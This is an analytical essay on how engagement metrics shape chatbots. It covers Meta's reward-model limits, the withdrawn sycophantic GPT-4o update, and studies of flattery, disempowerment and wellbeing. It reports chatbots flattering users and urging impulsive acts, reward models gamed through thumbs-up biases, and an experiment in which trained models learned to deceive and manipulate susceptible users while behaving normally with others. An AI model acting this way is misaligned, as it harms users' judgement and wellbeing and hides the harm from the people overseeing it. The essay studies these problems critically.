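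Suppose a group has 100 active users. Eighty of them send an average of 12 messages each and the other 20 send an average of 2, so the total is 1,000 messages and depth is 10 messages per user. If a new version drives away the 20 light users and the rest don't change, the total falls to 960 but depth rises to 12. The company would record a 20% improvement in depth, even though the change only lost it users. Depth can also mislead in the other direction. A version that attracted 20 more light users would lower depth even if nobody else wrote any less.

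Measuring breadth would reveal the loss, much as counting active users does in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Dividing total messages by the number of people in the group, including those who sent none, would avoid the problem entirely.

The trap probably doesn't explain Meta's largest gains. Version 13 raised depth by 19.4% and breadth by 2.1%. Version 14 raised depth by 11.2% and breadth by 8.8%, the largest increase in breadth. These look like real increases in use, at least for the week of the test.

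| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
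| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

In its introduction, Meta counts seven of these eight versions as improvements on both measures, but the figures in its appendix show only six, because version 8 had slightly lower breadth and version 12 had lower depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both measures by more than chance would easily explain.

### What went wrong with version 12

Each win rate in the table is the share of cases in which the reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old version's. A rate of 50% means no overall difference. Version 12, the earlier example of a prediction gap, had the highest win rate of any version on conversations with the public, yet in the live test breadth hardly changed and depth fell by just enough to be statistically significant.

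A warning sign had appeared before the release, when the reward model scored version 12 above the older version in only 43.7% of comparisons on conversations from internal testing. Meta concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably.

Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. A limit is sensible because a reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers very unlike those it learned from, but the evidence for 65% is thin. Version 11 had already exceeded it, with a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic, and had produced one of the largest gains in depth. Meta states that versions 13 to 15 kept to the rule, yet its appendix lists a rate of 68.1% for version 14, which had the best breadth result. A second type of reward model gave version 14 a rate of 64.0%, just under the limit.

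Version 12 stands out more clearly when its win rates on the two kinds of traffic are compared. They were 27 points apart, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Meta now also treats a large gap as a warning sign. Because there has been only one failure, nobody can know how well either rule would predict the next one.

### Why thumbs-up and replies are easy to exploit

Meta also decided not to use predicted thumbs-up or replies as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It found four biases that a chatbot could exploit to get a higher score without giving better answers:

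- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained on these reactions favours long answers over asking what the person meant.
- **Ending bias.** People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks, compliments and good wishes are common. The reward model then learns to score flattery and farewells highly.
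- **Different rates for different uses.** The balance of positive and negative reactions varies between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model can do well by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the answer.
- **Influence of earlier messages.** If the user already sounded pleased, a thumbs-up is more likely whatever comes next. The reward model may give the latest answer credit for the user's existing mood.

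Better training could reduce the last two problems, because they come from shortcuts in the reward model. Delayed feedback and ending bias are harder to remove, because they reflect how users behave. Even a reward model that predicted thumbs-up perfectly would undervalue clarifying questions and overvalue goodbyes. The results that Han and colleagues got from hearts, with fewer questions and more farewells, are consistent with these two biases.

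Using the signals only to help select training examples limits the damage. The chatbot can copy only answers that an existing model has already written, and the annotators' reward model still counts for more in the ranking. But selection is also a form of optimisation, and Meta repeats it with every version, so a slight preference for flattering answers could build up. Meta doesn't report whether this happened.

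### What Meta measured

Meta also checked for some problems that engagement figures would not show. It tracked how well the characters followed their creators' descriptions, which it calls steerability. The share of answers that broke these instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Unnecessary refusals in internal tests fell from 19.6% to 14.6% between the first version and the last. These changes plausibly helped users as well as Meta, since a person who sets up a patient language tutor presumably wants it to stay patient and keep teaching.

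Before release, a new version had to pass automated safety checks and a review in which testers tried to provoke unsafe answers. The published results don't include rates of safety violations, so outsiders can't tell whether safety improved or worsened as engagement rose.

None of the outcomes in the main report or its appendices measures users' wellbeing, although Meta names wellbeing among the purposes of the product. The closest is "positive sentiment", which rose from 47.3% of answers in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, but it describes the tone of the chatbot's answers, not how users felt. An active user who sends 19% more messages may be enjoying a better story, or may be staying up later with a character because they have nobody else to talk to. Depth would rise by the same amount in either case. A seven-day test would also end before most lasting effects on sleep, friendships or loneliness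 could appear.

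## What happens when a chatbot is tuned to what users approve of?

Meta avoided using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward because they favoured flattery and goodbyes. OpenAI did use such ratings as a reward in the ChatGPT update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and later withdrew. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it. Public knowledge of the case comes mainly from OpenAI's statements and a New York Times investigation that relies partly on anonymous employees.

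### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, which OpenAI retrained every few months to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores the model's answers during training on several reward signals, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

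The April update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory from earlier chats, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes to a chatbot's training can be harmless individually but harmful together. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The candid answer has the higher total as long as approval has less than 40% of the weight. If approval starts at 30% and two separate changes each add 6 percentage points, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Together they raise approval to 42%, and training starts to favour flattery whenever the model faces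 this choice.

OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding and chat looked good, as did its A/B tests, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, partly with MIT. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

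By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

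### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI had hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, according to the article, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

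Other details come from people the article doesn't name. Four employees said that one candidate for the April update, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

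OpenAI's account differs on this last point, saying that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning before the release, whereas the company describes only a vague one. Only the anonymous employees reported the higher daily return rate, and neither they nor OpenAI gave figures.

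Approval influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a measure in the launch test. If training raises approval by making answers more flattering, a test that measures approval will show an improvement. Return visits might have been a more independent check, but according to the four employees, they also rose, at least during a short test.

The test also compared HH only with the version already in use, which may itself have been too flattering. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its answers as more balanced. But Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. If each version is slightly more flattering than the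 one before, each A/B test will show only a small increase. A holdout that kept some users on a much older version would have shown the total change.

Because OpenAI withdrew HH so quickly, nobody knows whether people would have kept returning more often. People may enjoy flattery in one answer but find it irritating after fifty. Complaints appeared online almost immediately, and one user mocked the update by asking about a "soggy cereal cafe", which ChatGPT said had potential. But people who complain online aren't a random sample of users, so their complaints don't show that most users disliked the update.

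Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over the following spring and summer. Individual cases also can't show how many of these people would have become ill without the chatbot.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the A/B results were good. This is sensible, because testers had sensed a problem that the metric didn't capture. However, it requires managers to let a few colleagues' impressions outweigh users' preference for a new version, which they had declined to do in April.

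### ChatGPT's aims and targets

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

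The same statement says OpenAI still pays attention to whether people return each day, week or month, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It doesn't explain how the company can tell whether people did what they came to do. Return visits are much easier to count, so they could well have more influence on everyday decisions.

The company also released its next default model, GPT-5, in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users thought it was cold and felt they had lost a friend.

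In October, according to four employees, Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and declared a "Code Orange". He said the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and repeated that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

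The 5% target gave product teams a deadline for raising daily use, which, according to the anonymous employees, a sycophantic version had raised six months earlier. The target is consistent with the August statement, which had kept return visits as a measure. It doesn't prove that OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT more flattering, since daily use can also rise because new people join or existing users find more things to do with it.

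OpenAI also began letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". Altman said the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. Its analysis of conversations after GPT-5's release had found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. A further 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures are based on what people wrote and don't show that ChatGPT caused their condition.

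### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's design

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" that is especially dangerous for adolescents. The state alleges that ChatGPT's memory of past chats lets it reinforce whatever people tell it, drawing them "further and further into engagement". It also accuses OpenAI of trading users' safety for a higher market value.

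PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Florida uses OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o as evidence. It also mentions a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what people asked, because a chatbot that agrees to rewrite emails and correctly confirms facts will often say "yes" without flattering anyone.

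Later in June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena demands records on how the company keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had measures to protect its customers (Fortune, 2026). If records of the April 2025 A/B tests become public, they could show how much HH raised approval and return visits.

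Eight more states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users to plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, break reminders and models suited to users' ages. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

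Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the allegations could date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

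The states and OpenAI disagree about intent as well as harm. The states say OpenAI built agreeableness into ChatGPT to win trust, while OpenAI says the sycophancy of April 2025 was an unintended result of how it combined rewards. OpenAI's statements and the Times investigation both describe a decision to release a version because users liked it, despite some staff members' doubts, but neither describes a decision to make ChatGPT flattering.

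### How flattering advice affects people

The GPT-4o case can't show whether flattery harms the average user, because OpenAI didn't measure that. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in randomised experiments, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026).

Cheng and colleagues first checked how common sycophancy was by giving 11 leading models requests for advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

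They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table shows how many points supportive replies moved people's answers on a seven-point scale.

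| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

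People who read supportive replies were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read critical replies. They also rated the replies more highly and were more inclined to come back, so an A/B test that measured approval and return visits would have favoured the flattering version.

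The reply's tone, warm or neutral, made no clear difference to people's judgements of the dispute, and neither did whether they thought a person had written it. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to prevent the effect. Participants often described the supportive chatbots as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many didn't notice the flattery.

These experiments are limited as evidence of harm because they compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition (Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval). Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so both the supportive and the critical chatbot could have misled users, depending on whether they were in the right. The experiments with imagined disputes are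 clearer on this point because the forum had judged the person to be at fault, although its users have their own biases.

Cheng and colleagues also asked about intentions right after a single exchange. They didn't observe whether anyone came back a week later or whether any real relationship got worse.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at how people rate such answers in ordinary use. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and they studied Claude's own users. They looked for conversations with the potential to "disempower" someone in one of three ways:

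- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could lead the person to believe something false, for example by confirming that strangers are following them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the person leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the person hands over decisions that depend on their own values, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

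To find out how common these were, they used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. More than 95% of the main classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human labels, on a scale from none to severe. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, but it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in conversations about software (under 1%).

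Such rare problems are easy to miss. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 47% chance of containing no severe reality distortion. Yet if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, severe reality distortion would occur in about 76,000 of them.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval using a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion, and this was consistent across subjects.

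The results changed when the researchers looked for signs that the person had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

| | Share of thumbs-ups when there was potential for distortion | Share of thumbs-ups when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement distortion | Above average | Well below average |
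| Action distortion | Above average | Well below average |

Approval therefore reflected only some harms. Some people who had sent a message Claude wrote for them came back to say that they regretted it instantly or that it hadn't sounded like them. They knew something had gone wrong, and their ratings tended to show it. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy usually didn't realize anything was wrong. Some even thanked Claude for opening their eyes, so a false belief can raise approval for as long as the person holds it.

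But this contrast is partly due to how the researchers identified harm. They often relied on expressions of regret to recognise distorted actions and value judgements, and people who express regret are likely to leave a poor rating. Someone who regretted a message but never mentioned it to Claude wouldn't appear in the data.

The ratings also come only from users who chose to leave them, and the researchers couldn't see how those users would have rated more careful answers. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may give a thumbs-up because the message is well written, but might have been just as happy with help writing their own.

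It is also debatable how many of these conversations were harmful. Sharma and colleagues measured mainly the potential for harm, and they accept that people may reasonably want to defer to someone else. In their example, a tired person who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the chatbot to decide what they should do. One answer tells them to stop and eat, while the other gives the same advice but leaves the decision to them. The researchers' classifier counted the first answer as disempowering, but many people would find it more helpful.

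### What training does with these preferences

High ratings for a harmful answer matter more if a company trains its chatbot on them. Sharma and colleagues studied this using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used best-of-n selection to see which ones the reward model scored highest.

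Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. This is more reassuring than the raw ratings, since the reward model did not clearly score such answers higher, perhaps because its training covered honesty and harm as well as what people like. But it didn't penalise them either, so a company that wanted fewer would have to train for that separately. The prompts were artificial and the classifier was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

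In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning, with ratings from simulated users as the main reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who would reward them for it. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

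It may seem surprising that such a small group could affect training. Suppose a manipulative answer raises the average rating from susceptible users by a, but lowers it by b among the rest. A model that gives everyone the same kind of answer gains from manipulation only if

0.02a > 0.98b, or a > 49b

so the other 98% of users usually protect the susceptible ones. But a model that can tell the groups apart from what they write doesn't have to pay that cost. It gains from manipulating the susceptible users whenever a is above zero, however few of them there are.

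The change would barely show in average ratings. If approval among the susceptible 2% of users rose from 60% to 90%, overall approval would rise by 0.6 percentage points, which the company would take as a small improvement. Staff who tested the chatbot would see nothing wrong unless they wrote like susceptible users.

Williams and Carroll's experiment shows that even if most people's conversations look normal, a company can't assume its chatbot is safe for everyone. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real products, because the users were simulated and the models are now old. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a more general shift in behaviour that ordinary users noticed within days.

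### What approval still tells a company

Ratings can still be useful. OpenAI defended them even in its account of the failed update, writing that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Users readily notice code that doesn't run or a needless refusal. People who regretted sending Claude's messages gave low ratings, which suggests that users also report some more personal harms once they notice them.

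Thumbs-downs and thumbs-ups may not be equally informative. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 90% of answers with obvious faults and 10% of sound answers, which they may find unwelcome or dull. They give one to only 5% of answers that are flattering but wrong.

| Kind of answer | Number | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously faulty | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| Flattering but wrong | 100 | 95 | 5 |
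| Sound | 750 | 675 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 | 215 |

With these invented numbers, 63% of thumbs-downs go to answers with an obvious fault, although only 15% of all answers have one, so a thumbs-down is worth investigating. A thumbs-up rules out most obvious faults, but users give it slightly more often to flattering answers than to sound ones, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

If the company uses the ratings to turn all the faulty answers into sound ones, approval rises from 78.5% to 90.5% and users are better off. If it then replaces 400 sound answers with flattering ones, approval rises again, to 92.5%, but users are worse off. Approval can therefore be a good guide while a chatbot makes many obvious mistakes and become a poor one as those mistakes disappear.

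Claude's ratings could fit either stage. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, while the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also increased. Sharma and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation. Better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the ratings that remain. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or its answers may have changed, and the rise in approval alone can't show which of these happened.

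## Do people who return to a chatbot, or use it longer, end up better off?

OpenAI defends measuring return visits by saying they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This assumes that people come back mainly because earlier visits did them good. The assumption is doubtful for social media feeds, since people who left Facebook felt slightly better, yet nearly everyone who was free to return did. Researchers have tested the assumption for chatbots by changing how a chatbot behaves and following its users for weeks.

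### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure a person gets from something, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. A thumbs-up is closer to liking and a return visit is closer to wanting, but neither is the same as benefit.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's friendliness could make engagement stop tracking user benefit. They took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and added a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activity as it wrote. Adding the pattern made the model "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, professed feelings, talked about itself and showed a friend's interest in the user. Subtracting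 it made the model formal and distant. Users can't easily override the pattern by asking the model to behave differently, as they can with a written instruction. The researchers made five versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the model's ordinary behaviour at 0.

The researchers recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK census, and randomly assigned each to one version of the model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy debates, and whether the model could remember earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the final survey a month later.

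| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Engagingness, first session | +11 points |
| Engagingness, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Likeability, average over the month | +5.4 points |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
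| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100. The gap in engagingness shrank because people gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. A company that compared the versions after one conversation would have found an advantage nearly three times as large as the one left after 20. If it had also asked about helpfulness, it would have found no sign that the warm versions were more helpful.

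Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of around +0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and placed the typical 2025 model at about +0.28. A company that made such a model slightly warmer would therefore probably increase both liking and wanting.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting in several ways. One was sadness at the end of conversations, which they call separation distress. It was higher with the warm versions and rose over the month in every group. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something is ending. The wish for future companionship is harder to explain that way. A month of warm conversations increased it, but a single one had no clear effect a month later.

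At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model, which took extra time, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once. But on average, warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because the coldest version also got many. This behavioural test supports the link between warmth and attachment less clearly than the questionnaires do.

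Kirk and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a decoupling of liking from wanting. That fits the trends, though people still found the warm versions more engaging at the end. The researchers also checked how many individuals followed the pattern. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would show both changes even if the two were unrelated. The percentage who did show both is therefore not alarming in itself. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed both changes. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

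The trial is limited as a test of return rates because everyone had a conversation scheduled each weekday. The researchers measured how much people wanted to continue, not how often they would have come back on their own.

### Whether the month did people any good

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Warmth made no detectable difference to either score. For emotional health, an effect larger than 0.05 SD in either direction is unlikely. The effect of leaving Facebook is slightly larger than that. Warm versions put people in a slightly better mood immediately after each chat, but this gain also shrank over the month.

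The topic of conversation mattered more. People who discussed personal matters became 8.6 points more reliant on the model than people who discussed politics, and their desire for future AI companionship was 7.5 points higher, yet their emotional health ended up 0.06 SD worse. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is the trial's most direct evidence that a chatbot can make people want more of it without making them better off.

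The group that had only one conversation gives a rough idea of how people would have fared with almost no use. Compared with that group, people who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, and people who discussed personal matters had about the same. This suggests that the people who discussed personal matters missed out on a gain rather than being harmed. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

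For the same reason, the paper's claim that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" needs some care. The trial shows fairly convincingly that making a chatbot warmer brought no benefit over a month. Its evidence on whether people gained from using a chatbot at all is weaker, and for one of the two topics it suggests they did. The trial also used a general-purpose model that was not trained for therapy and is now old.

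### Why heavy users can look worse off

People who used ChatGPT more ended up worse off in a 28-day wellbeing trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice). The trial was completed by 981 people.

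Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more compulsive use. If heavy use caused these differences, longer sessions would be a sign of harm.

Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but each person decided how long to talk. Average use ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't account for what happens during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and therefore talk to ChatGPT more.

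In an invented example, heavy chatbot use lowers each person's loneliness by 2 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have a bad month, which raises their loneliness from 30 to 50. Half of those 200 use the chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the other 800.

| | Ordinary month | Bad month | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80 people, loneliness 28 | 100 people, loneliness 48 | 39.1 |
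| Light users | 720 people, loneliness 30 | 100 people, loneliness 50 | 32.4 |

In this example, heavy users are almost 7 points lonelier than light users, even though the chatbot made every one of them less lonely. The link seen in real users could have arisen the same way, or heavy use could be harmful, or both. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, describes the links between extended use and worse outcomes as "not causal".

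In the randomised part of the trial, people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. According to the joint summary, the engaging-voice group did not end up worse off, which suggests that the extra minutes did no serious harm. This is only weak evidence that longer use is safe, because the difference was under two minutes a day and speaking aloud may have benefits that hid some harm.

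Fang and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. This comparison is not fully reliable, because the voice itself led people to talk for longer. Someone who uses the text version for ten minutes a day is unusually keen, but ten minutes is less unusual with the engaging voice. Matching people on minutes therefore compares keener text users with more typical voice users, which loses some of the benefit of randomisation.

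On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined completed the trial, and they may have responded differently from those who dropped out.

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use of ChatGPT. The researchers used AI classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as affection or requests for support, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most almost never showed these signs. Only the most emotionally involved tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

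Averages over all users would therefore reveal little about this small group. Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for up to three months and found that only a small number showed an increase in emotional involvement. They couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in people's lives had caused the increases.

### Surveys of people who use AI companions

People who use companion apps are a more obvious group to study for lasting effects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. About 240 of them also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

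People reported higher wellbeing when the app was a bigger part of their daily lives. But those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than those who used it mainly for other purposes, such as entertainment. The gap was wider for companionship users who also made the app a bigger part of their daily lives or confided in it more. A company that measured only minutes of use would have grouped all these people together.

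The difference between them may have existed before they used the app. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low wellbeing could lead people to seek companionship there. Stanford University (2026) nevertheless quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey was taken at only one time, so it can't show whether the same people felt lonelier after using the app than before.

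Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed their participants again after about a year for *Living with AI Companions*, and 439 of 1,182 responded. People who had used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and those who were heavily involved a year later had slightly lower wellbeing. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to spending less time with other people in person.

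The estimated effect is very small. Someone whose intensity of use began one standard deviation (SD) above average would, by continuing to use the app heavily, end up about 0.03 SD lower in wellbeing. Apart from this effect through continued heavy use, use at the start did not clearly predict wellbeing a year later. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time, so the links between them may not be causal. For example, a person who had just moved to a new city might see their friends less, feel worse and talk to an AI character more, without the chatbot having caused any of it.

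More intense use was associated with higher wellbeing in the first survey and lower wellbeing in the second. The two analyses adjusted for different factors, and the second included only people who answered again. A link whose direction depends on such choices is a poor basis for deciding whether long sessions are good for users.

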